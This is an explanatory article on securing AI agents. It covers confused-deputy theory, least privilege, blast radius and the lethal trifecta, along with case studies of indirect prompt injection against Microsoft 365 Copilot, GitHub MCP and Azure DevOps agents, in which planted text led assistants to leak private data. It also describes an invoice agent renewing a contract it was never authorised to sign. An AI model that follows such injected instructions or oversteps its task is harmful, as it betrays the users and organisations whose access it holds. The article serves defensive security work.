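# Limiting what AI agents can damage: identity, scope and isolation when an agent acts on everything it reads

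## What perimeter security assumes and what agents change

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, searching files, sending messages or changing records. Software called the harness assembles the model's input text, passes its chosen actions to the tools and returns the results to the model. Companies give agents accounts and credentials so they can act on someone's behalf. Agent security aims to keep an agent from doing harm with those accounts when it makes a mistake or when someone outside the company steers it.

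Older defences handle the steering badly, and an ordinary task is enough to show why. Suppose an employee of a small retailer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email about a failed stock update, and then to run the company's script that checks whether the stock file is complete. The employee types two sentences. The agent works from a good deal more:

| Text that reaches the model | Who can write or change it |
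|---|---|
| Standing instructions in the harness | The retailer, or the firm that sells the agent |
| The request | The employee |
| Descriptions of the available tools | Whoever maintains each tool, often an outside firm |
| The email, with quoted replies and attachments | The supplier, anyone who wrote earlier in the thread, and anyone who has got into the supplier's mailbox |
| The script's output, including error messages and product names | The script's author, and everyone who can add an entry to the stock file |
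| Notes the agent saved from earlier tasks | The agent, from whatever it was reading at the time |

The tool descriptions often arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Only the top two rows come from people who should be giving this agent instructions. But all six reach the model as one run of text, and any of them can change what it does next. If someone puts instructions for the agent in the email, the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to write something it will later read.

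### Origin, identity and permission

Perimeter security filters traffic at the edge of a network and trusts what is inside. The usual tool is a firewall between the company's machines and the internet. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that users who had logged in got access to a broad collection of resources on the internal network. Intruders who got past the edge also got broad access and could then move from machine to machine. The guide compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as safe. Once staff work from home and data sits in several cloud services, a company also no longer has a single edge to defend.

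Zero trust grew out of these complaints. It checks every request for access, whatever network the request comes from. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was publicising the core idea in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside, so each protected resource has its own access check, in which a policy engine decides whether this subject may have this resource now. The decision can depend on who the subject is, how strong the proof of identity is, whether the device has its security patches, the time and place of the request, and whether the behaviour fits past usage. Access lasts for a session, covers only what the task needs, and does not extend to other resources. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build example zero trust systems from commercial products.

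Together, the two approaches check where a request comes from, which identity is behind it, and whether that identity has permission. Suppose somebody has hijacked the supplier's mailbox, and the email includes an instruction to collect the retailer's customer list and send it to an outside address.

1. The email arrives from a real supplier's real account. It carries no malware, so the mail filter delivers it. Nothing but text has crossed the perimeter.
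2. The agent reads the email and the model produces a request to open the customer list.
3. The request starts on a company machine, running software that the company installed. Its origin is fine.
4. The harness attaches the employee's token, a digital credential that a program presents to a service to gain access. The token is genuine and nobody has stolen it. The machine is fully patched. The identity is fine.
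5. The employee has the right to open the customer list and to send mail outside the company. Permission is fine, twice.

All of those results are correct, but none of the checks covers which text led to the request, and the request contains no record of it.

Rose and colleagues were aware of something close to this. They concede that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account can reach, such as the employee database if the login belongs to a human resources employee. In a short passage on automated tools that administer security systems, they also warn that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker isn't authorized to perform. They were writing in 2020 about a different kind of software, and treated this as one risk among many.

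Zero trust still helps here. An agent whose account cannot open the payroll cannot leak it, whatever the email contains, and companies use per-resource gates to set that limit. The behavioural signals probably help less, because they compare a request with past usage, and an agent's normal activity already consists of opening assorted files and sending assorted messages in no fixed order.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, trace the gap to security engineers' old habit of treating authorisation as a stand-in for trust. The engineers assumed that anything that had logged in would behave predictably afterwards. But an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read.

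Shi and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no checker can determine in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. If such a checker existed, it could examine an agent that simulates another program and takes the forbidden action if and only if that program stops. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the program stops, which would solve the halting problem. No general method can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

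Shi and colleagues conclude that static access controls are structurally incapable of governing agents, but their proof, though sound, doesn't establish that. It shows only that we can't certify every possible agent in advance. A gate in front of the customer list doesn't depend on such certification, because it blocks the request when the request arrives. The main limit of fixed permissions is that they can't separate good uses of an allowed action from bad ones, as in the email example. Shi and colleagues are right that checking one step at a time doesn't fix this, because a harmless-looking step, such as listing a folder, can prepare for a destructive one.

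### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

If the checks on the request cannot catch the problem, the obvious alternative is to stop the model from following instructions in the email. Web developers mostly fixed what looks like the same bug.

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website's search box works by pasting the visitor's words into an SQL statement. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change what the statement does. This attack, called SQL injection, can at worst let a stranger copy or alter the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a statement with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's words separately as the placeholder's value, which the database never executes as a command. This works without anyone having to recognise an attack, so it also protects against injection attacks that nobody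 has invented yet.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two misleads people. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter's system has a model score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. That looks like SQL injection, where data also turns into an instruction. But a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model predicts the next token (here a fragment of a word, not a credential) from the tokens before it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both earlier tokens, and so are any markers a developer puts around the CV.

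A reasonable reply is that processors have no deep distinction between data and instructions either, since both are bytes in memory. Engineers added the distinction afterwards. One of David C's own examples is an ARM processor feature that tags memory with its purpose and enforces the separation. Someone might manage the same for language models.

The added layer in a processor or a database is a fixed mechanism, and an engineer can state how it behaves for every input. How a model handles a marker depends on its training, so the marker may work well on text that resembles the training examples and fail on text that doesn't. The NCSC argument is therefore about guarantees. It doesn't establish that injections usually succeed, which has to be measured, and David C concludes only that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

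The partial defences are still worth having. Developers can scan for injection attempts, train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in the data, or mark the untrusted text. Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder. David C is least keen on filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he advises buyers to be suspicious of any product that promises to stop prompt injection outright. Logging also helps, because attackers usually need several tries and a run of failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack.

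David C's main recommendation is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and design the system to limit what it can do when confused. If an agent can call tools, he assumes that the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The safeguards that matter are therefore deterministic ones, meaning ordinary code outside the model that restricts its actions regardless of its output. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

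David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. In the retailer example, the supplier has no right to run scripts on the retailer's machines or open the customer list. Under this rule, an agent that has read the supplier's email can't do either, so the leak is impossible.

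The retailer could still complete the task as the employee asked for it by splitting it into two sessions. One would read the email and have no tools, and the other would start fresh and run the script without ever receiving the email. This works because the script does not depend on anything in the message. If the employee had asked the agent to fix whatever the supplier was complaining about, the second session would need the email's contents, so the two could not be cleanly separated. Many of the tasks people want agents to do resemble this harder request.

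The NCSC post ends with the history of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose builders had not dealt with the risk. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches. David C worries that companies are now building language models into most applications without dealing with the risk, and that this time no complete fix will follow.

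### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The "deputy" in David C's phrase comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records.

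One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the possible repairs and finds none of them good. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers have good reasons to use those. It could reject names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access to it. It could reject only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

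The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence for its home directory, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

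*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the property behind the accident ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program names the thing it wants, and the system checks the request against whatever permissions the program has. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone worthy who walks up to it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program names a file, presents no credential, and succeeds or fails according to the account it runs under. Likewise, an agent that an employee starts on a laptop can open any file the employee can by naming it, unless someone has set it up differently.

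Miller and colleagues note that access lists generally name user accounts, because administrators can list and reason about them. They knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. A list of user accounts can name an employee, but not the employee's agent while it summarises a particular email. Proposals for credentials that cover a single task try to fill this gap.

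Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. With capabilities, the Tymshare customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer has no ticket for the billing file and so cannot give the compiler one. The compiler uses its own separate ticket for the statistics.

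Only some of this carries over to agents, and the important part does not. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could fix the problem once the system let them attach the right authority to each line. In an agent, the model picks the tool call based on text that the attacker may have helped write. If the agent holds two tickets, the email can influence which one it presents. Tickets still limit what is within reach, because an agent with no ticket for the customer list cannot leak it, but they do not keep the instructions of the agent's two masters separate. David C therefore holds that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only contain an agent that is one.

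Containment mostly means least privilege, a principle that also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder. Each program and user should have only the access that the job needs. Their 1975 glossary also defines a related idea that fits agents well, confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. For the retailer's task, least privilege would mean access to only one email, one script and one stock file. An agent that followed the injected instruction would then be unable to read the customer list or send mail.

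The difficulty is knowing what access the job needs. For a compiler, someone can work this out once. But an agent is appealing because it chooses its own steps, and an employee who cannot predict those steps will tend to grant enough access for any that might come up.

### Blast radius

Least privilege is a direction to move in, and it does not tell a company how exposed a particular agent leaves it. For that, people in the field talk about blast radius, the harm an agent can still cause, by mistake or manipulation, after all enforced controls have acted. The clearest breakdown is in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers published in August. OpenAI sells agents to the companies it is advising here, so it has an interest in the answer being that they can deploy them safely. The definitions are useful all the same:

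- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can get at: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the destinations it can send things to.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible once the security controls have done their work.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most serious result the agent can bring about by itself, up to the point where somebody or something else has to decide.

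OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If the company requires a person to approve each message before it goes out, the agent can still draft messages but can't send them on its own.

The maximum completed effect can be more than a draft, even when a person must approve the message before it is sent. By the time that person looks at it, the agent already has the records in its working text, and the approval covers only that message. If the agent can also, for example, fetch web pages or write to a system that outsiders can read, it can send the records that way without approval. A disclosure is also hard to take back. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send. Egress control,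 which limits the outside destinations to which a program can send data, restricts sending without relying on anyone's attention.

If the retailer's agent has the employee's full access, the worst it can do by itself is send the customer list to a stranger. If it has only the one email, the script and the stock file, with no outgoing mail or other way to send data out, the worst it can do by itself is write a false summary and perhaps botch a stock check. This limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, since the employee may pay or ship something because of the false summary.

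An agent can also exceed its task without any attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that is processing invoices when it finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription to keep the invoices moving. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask somebody, and a conventional program would stop because the case fell outside its rules. The agent may carry on, using a valid credential throughout. OpenAI concludes that a credential establishes access but does not settle which actions somebody has authorised. The payment system can enforce that distinction only if something other than the agent, such as a separate approval, marks where the task ends.

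In a companion example, the limits hold. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. The repository's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but production is unaffected.

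These measures have no units, and OpenAI presents them only as a quick way to compare deployments. They are only as good as the list of paths behind them, and the customer-case example shows how easily a team can leave one out. OpenAI therefore recommends reviewing capabilities in combination, because reading sensitive data and sending messages each look tolerable until one agent can do both. It also points out that a harness does not isolate anything by itself, so isolation has to come from the environment in which the agent runs.

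### How much of this is new

*AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026), an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This argument has considerable merit. The retailer's agent could leak the customer list because the employee's account could already open the list and email it. The confused deputy problem dates from the 1970s, and companies have faced phishing for decades because employees also follow instructions in deceptive emails. OpenAI tells security managers that the underlying concepts should be familiar to them.

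An agent inherits its access, but it can take direction from any sentence it reads, and no equivalent of the parameterised query prevents this. The Tymshare customer, by contrast, could steer the compiler only through the file name, and anyone looking for the vulnerability could have listed the places where the compiler accepted input.

Agents also make excess permissions more dangerous. Companies have always given programs broader access than they need, mostly without harm, because a conventional program follows a path that its developers set in advance and never uses the extra permissions. An agent chooses its path as it goes, so instructions in a stranger's email can lead it to use permissions that sat unused for years.

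The comparison to phishing is the strongest argument for Cosgrove's position, but it holds only in part. An employee who gets a strange request can hesitate or ask a colleague, while an agent may act on it immediately. Many companies also run agents on the same few models, so wording that fools one agent has a fair chance of fooling others, which is much less true of employees.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents selected themselves, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it is consistent with how agents work.

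Tidying up permissions removes only the inherited part of the risk. Even with the narrowest account that lets it do its job, the retailer's agent can read the supplier's email and run the script. Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox therefore keeps some influence over a command on the retailer's machine, and how much depends on what the script accepts.

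## EchoLeak: an outside email and an assistant with internal access

Researchers have built a leak much like the retailer's hypothetical one against a widely used product. In January 2025 a team at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to extract a company's internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attacker only had to send an email. The team called the flaw EchoLeak, reported it privately to Microsoft, and published it on 11 June 2025. It is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

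Reddy and Gujral (2025) compiled the case study *EchoLeak* from public material. They note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

### How the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question about work, other software searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model receives the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, lists chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents, and Teams conversations among the data at risk. Anyone who could email the employee could add text to the material the software searched.

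An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which the employee didn't need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It wrote sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee saw at most a broken image, but the chat window had automatically tried to load it, as browsers do, and the request carried the details to the outsider's server.

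Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. But the victim still has to use Copilot, and its search has to retrieve the email. The outsider couldn't choose when the victim used Copilot or what they asked, and could take only what was in Copilot's input at the time.

Displaying an answer from Copilot caused a network request to an address the model had written. A security team listing Copilot's tools might well have missed this and classed it as a program that only reads and answers, because it couldn't send email on its own.

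### What each control checked

Microsoft and its customers had several controls along this path, including two that Microsoft had built for this kind of attack.

| Control | What it checked | Why that did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filtering | Spam and malware | The email was only text, with no harmful attachment |
| Injection classifier | Whether incoming text looked like an attempt to instruct the assistant | A classifier judges wording, and the researchers found wording that it accepted |
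| Login | Whether the person using Copilot belonged to the organisation | The employee did, and the outsider never needed to log in |
| File permissions | Whether the employee could read each document | The employee could, and no check asked whether the email's sender could |
| Link removal | Whether Copilot's answer contained links to outside sites | The filter recognised some forms of link and missed others |
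| Content security policy | Whether the browser was loading material from an approved domain | It was, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request |

Microsoft could repair the classifier and the link filter because both had made wrong decisions. The login and file-permission checks had worked correctly, and tightening them would have helped only if the employee lost access to documents the job required. The content security policy correctly approved the data's first destination, but the data then went on to another.

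Aim Labs called the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Enforcing this would require a permission system to compare the employee's rights with those of everyone whose text was in the model's input, but Copilot's permissions covered only the employee. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because Copilot used the employee's authority to follow a stranger's instructions.

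### Severity, repair and harm

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, and TechRepublic gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Intruder also lists a lower score of 7.5, which counts as high. The lower score is for an attack over the network that needs no login or user action. It reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no damage to the data or service, which fits an attack that only copied information.

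Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, it had begun partial fixes by April 2025 and finished the work on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install.

No customer is known to have lost data. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, and victims would have had trouble noticing a theft that looked like a broken image. But the requests passed through a Microsoft service, so the company was better placed than anyone else to look for them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was real, but the only known attackers were researchers.

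### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Simon Willison published a short explanation of why this kind of theft keeps happening. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

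An attacker can make an agent with all three hand over its user's data. If any one is missing, this particular theft fails, because the agent has nothing worth stealing, never receives the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data out. Willison counts almost anything as a way to send data out, including a request to another program, an image that loads, or a link the user might click.

This test is appealing because nobody has to predict how the model will behave. Willison harshly criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can usually try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give better than even odds of success. Real attempts aren't independent, but a filter would still need to catch far more than 95% of attacks to be the only protection.

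Copilot had all three capabilities, and Microsoft's fix mainly removed the third, the ability to send data out. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip images and certain links from outside content. Copilot continued to read internal documents and outside mail, since people use it for that. Willison says vendors have usually handled such flaws by blocking the route the data took. He lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others.

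A vendor can close a route only in its own product. Willison worries more about people who assemble their own agents from MCP tools. One tool may read private files, another may fetch web pages, and a third may post messages. Even if each supplier has done a reasonable job, a user who combines these tools has created the trifecta.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can delete records from a company database, but cannot send anything out. An injected instruction could still make it wipe the database.

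Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends the idea to cases like this. Meta took its inspiration from Willison and from a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
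- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. The database agent therefore has all three properties, although it lacks the trifecta's means of sending data out. Under the rule, an agent whose task needs all three must either start a new session with a clean input or work under supervision, meaning a person's approval or some other reliable check.

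Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. Its developers could remove any one of the properties:

- Without [A], it processes mail only from trusted senders.
- Without [B], it runs in a test environment with no real data.
- Without [C], it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The first option relies on the sender's identity, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, as in the retailer example, and writes from a trusted address. The second is safe, but the assistant wouldn't be much use for email. So most office assistants will end up with the third, in which they read everything but do nothing outside the conversation without a check.

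Copilot probably looked like that kind of design before EchoLeak. It had no tool for sending mail, and its link filter and content security policy were meant to keep answers from contacting outside sites. A developer applying Meta's rule could have counted two properties and missed the third, [C]. The rule works only if developers identify every property a system has, and [C] is the hardest to identify because many ordinary features make network requests.

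Another of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's private information. Meta would let it visit addresses returned by trusted sources, but not addresses it composed itself. That restriction targets the weakness in EchoLeak, where the model put the stolen details into an address it had written. An agent could still leak a little information through its choice of which approved address to visit, but it couldn't put a whole document into an address.

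Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might first browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining that access. The web text is still in its input and may still influence it, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds.

### The objection to "two is safe"

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praises the rule for covering harmful actions as well as theft, and calls it the best practical advice available while no one has a dependable defence against injection. In a later update to the post, he objected to Meta's diagram marking the overlap of [A] and [C] as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data or access to private systems. Making an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

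One of the rule's authors replied in the same discussion that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can therefore change only things that matter little to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. The author accepted that "safe" was the wrong label, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The rule was meant as a minimum for preventing the worst results of injection, and more protection might be needed.

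The reply answers the objection but makes the rule somewhat less simple. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts answers from a company's social media account. It has no confidential data, so a developer might record it as having only [A] and [C]. A stranger could then get it to post something defamatory. On Meta's reading, the developer made a mistake, because the account is itself a sensitive system and the agent has all three properties. That seems right, but to apply the rule correctly, the developer must first think about what a hijacked account could do.

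An agent that combines [A] and [B] can also do harm by giving a false answer, like the false summary in the retailer example. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that its rule does not prevent. That classification seems optimistic for misinformation such as a false bank account number for a supplier.

Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background. Approval would have stopped EchoLeak only if Copilot had asked before loading each outside image, and people would soon have approved those requests without reading them.

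### Office assistants in 2026

Researchers reported several more flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot during 2026.

In June the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which did require a click on a link. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that filter suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it. One click could expose emails, calendar details and indexed files. In *SearchLeak*, Varonis's own account, Taler (2026) adds one-time login codes, which could give an attacker a way into other accounts. Microsoft marked the flaw critical but scored it at 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft has since mitigated it.

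*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, August 2026) described an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The document opened a live channel between the chat session and an outsider, who could send Copilot further prompts and read the replies. The EchoLeak email had to specify in advance what to look for, whereas an attacker using ChatMate who found a mention of a merger could then ask for the contract.

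The nearest relative of EchoLeak came on 3 December, from the same team, which had by then become part of Cato Networks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click chains. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three started with an unread email that Copilot later retrieved, and that they differed in how the data left:

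| Way out | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access | 17 September 2026 |
| A document that Copilot saved, containing a link that Microsoft's background processing later followed | 11 November 2026 |
| An image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Cato had reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and it knows of no affected customers. Microsoft rated the code-interpreter flaw critical, scoring it 8.6. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the chains, and the researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

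ReLeak is good evidence that the 2025 fix closed only one route for data to leave Copilot. Eighteen months after the EchoLeak disclosure, the same kind of email could still steer Copilot towards the same kind of data, and its abilities to show images, save files and run code provided other routes out. Microsoft had meant to cut the code interpreter off from the network altogether. That design was sound, and Microsoft could fix the flaw in it without changing the design. The other two routes relied on ordinary Microsoft services fetching addresses, as they are meant to do.

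Little public evidence suggests that vendors now design office assistants to break the combination. The fixes for ReLeak again closed individual exits. Closing every exit would mean reviewing each new feature for network requests, including those that another service makes later on the assistant's behalf.

Reddy and Gujral would remove the untrusted content instead. An assistant would answer only from internal sources unless the user asked it to include outside mail. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown outside senders is never used to answer questions about internal projects. They ran no experiments, but the argument follows from how the attack worked. Under this default, though, an employee who asks what is holding up an order would get an answer that leaves out the supplier's explanation. If the employee then asks Copilot to include the supplier's email, all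 three parts of the trifecta are present again for that question. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts, but these protect only the customers who turn them on.

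## Repository agents: one developer's token across many projects

A software developer can assemble the whole trifecta by connecting a single MCP tool to an agent. Developers keep code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history, on services such as GitHub and Microsoft's Azure DevOps. People also discuss the code there. They report bugs by filing issues and propose changes by opening pull requests, which contain the change, a description and a discussion. Strangers routinely do both on public GitHub repositories, and maintainers generally want them to.

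An agent connected to one of these services often works through the developer's own account. That account may have access to an employer's private code, a few open-source projects and some personal files, because the developer works on all of them. The agent can open any of it, even when its job is to read one bug report.

### Two demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May by a security company in Zurich, showed the risk of giving an agent one token for many projects. GitHub offers an MCP server, a program that lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests. The researchers set up an account with one public repository, containing a small game, and several private ones. In the public repository, they filed an issue containing instructions for an agent. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to look at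 the open issues.

The agent read the issue and followed the instructions in it. It opened the private repositories and put what it found into a new pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. All of this was demonstration data.

The agent could see the private data because the server works through the user's account. The researchers did not use a bug in the server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the disclosure, that this one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta.

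Fourteen months later, Manifold Security disclosed a closely related vulnerability in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps. Companies divide their work on Azure DevOps into projects and can give a person access to only some of them. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack in which someone with access to one project opened a pull request there. A developer with wider access asked an agent to review it. The agent opened a pipeline (an automated sequence that builds and tests code) in another project, copied confidential pages from that project's wiki, and posted them to the attacker's pull request.

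| | GitHub, May 2025 | Azure DevOps, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with access to one project |
| What the agent read | An issue | A pull request description |
| Whose access it used | The repository owner's | The reviewer's |
| What that access reached | The owner's private repositories | A pipeline and a wiki in a project closed to the attacker |
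| Where the data came out | A pull request on the public repository | The attacker's own pull request |

Both agents were confused deputies. The GitHub attacker was an outsider, but the Azure DevOps attacker could have been a contractor or a new employee, and that attack crossed a boundary the company had set between its own teams.

In both cases the data left through the same service that stored it. An egress rule limiting the agent to GitHub would have permitted every step of the GitHub leak. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the wiki pages only moved from one project to another, so a monitor looking for traffic to unfamiliar addresses would have flagged nothing.

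### Approvals and vendor responses

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers think developers who check each action can avoid the leak, but suspect that many choose "always allow". That seems likely, since reading a list of issues can mean confirming a dozen harmless calls.

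A confirmation would still be more useful here than in the EchoLeak case, because a request to open a private repository looks odd when the developer has just asked about public bug reports, while a request to load an image doesn't stand out. Underhill recommends requiring approval for cross-project access and data retrieval. If the harness required approval only before the agent moved from one project to another, the developer would see fewer prompts and be more likely to read them.

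Some teams start reviews automatically whenever a pull request arrives, so there is nobody to ask for approval. In June, Microsoft (2026) advised treating automated AI workflows that read untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if they can also reach secrets, read files or communicate externally. This test is stricter than the trifecta because untrusted content plus any one of those capabilities is enough to make a workflow high-risk.

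In August 2025, GitHub began scanning MCP tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials, and gave prompt injection as one reason (GitHub, 2025). The scan should catch an agent pasting a password or access token into a public discussion, which is probably the most damaging thing it could paste. But it would presumably have missed everything leaked in the demonstration, because a salary, a relocation plan and the name of a private project are not credentials.

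Before the Azure DevOps disclosure, Microsoft's server already marked text from pipelines and wikis as untrusted, a defence against injection called spotlighting. However, the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not mark them. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, but Underhill's account of 22 July mentions no fix.

Extending the marking to every tool would be a worthwhile fix, but it would not narrow the reviewer's access. An injection that gets past the marking would still reach every project the reviewer can open.

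### Twenty repositories or one

A developer who works on twenty repositories, one public and nineteen private, might ask an agent to review a stranger's pull request on the public one. The agent's token could cover all twenty repositories or only the one under review, and it could allow only reading or writing as well.

| Token covers | Read only | Read and write |
|---|---|---|
| The repository under review | The agent can read what the stranger could already read | The agent can also post there and propose or make changes |
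| All twenty repositories | The agent can read nineteen private repositories but cannot post through GitHub | The agent can read all nineteen, publish what it finds, and change code in any of the twenty |

The leak in the GitHub demonstration needed the bottom-right combination. Removing either the extra repositories or write access would have stopped it, but limiting the repositories protects more. With a read-only token for twenty repositories, the agent can still read private code, and it could leak that code through another tool, such as one that fetches web pages. With a token for only the one public repository, the agent has no private code to leak, whatever other tools it has.

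Write access can cause a second kind of harm, which the demonstrations did not explore. An agent that can change code in twenty repositories could damage twenty products and harm the people who install them. Requiring someone else to approve each change before it is merged would limit this harm considerably. It would not limit the leak, because opening a pull request publishes its contents before anyone approves it.

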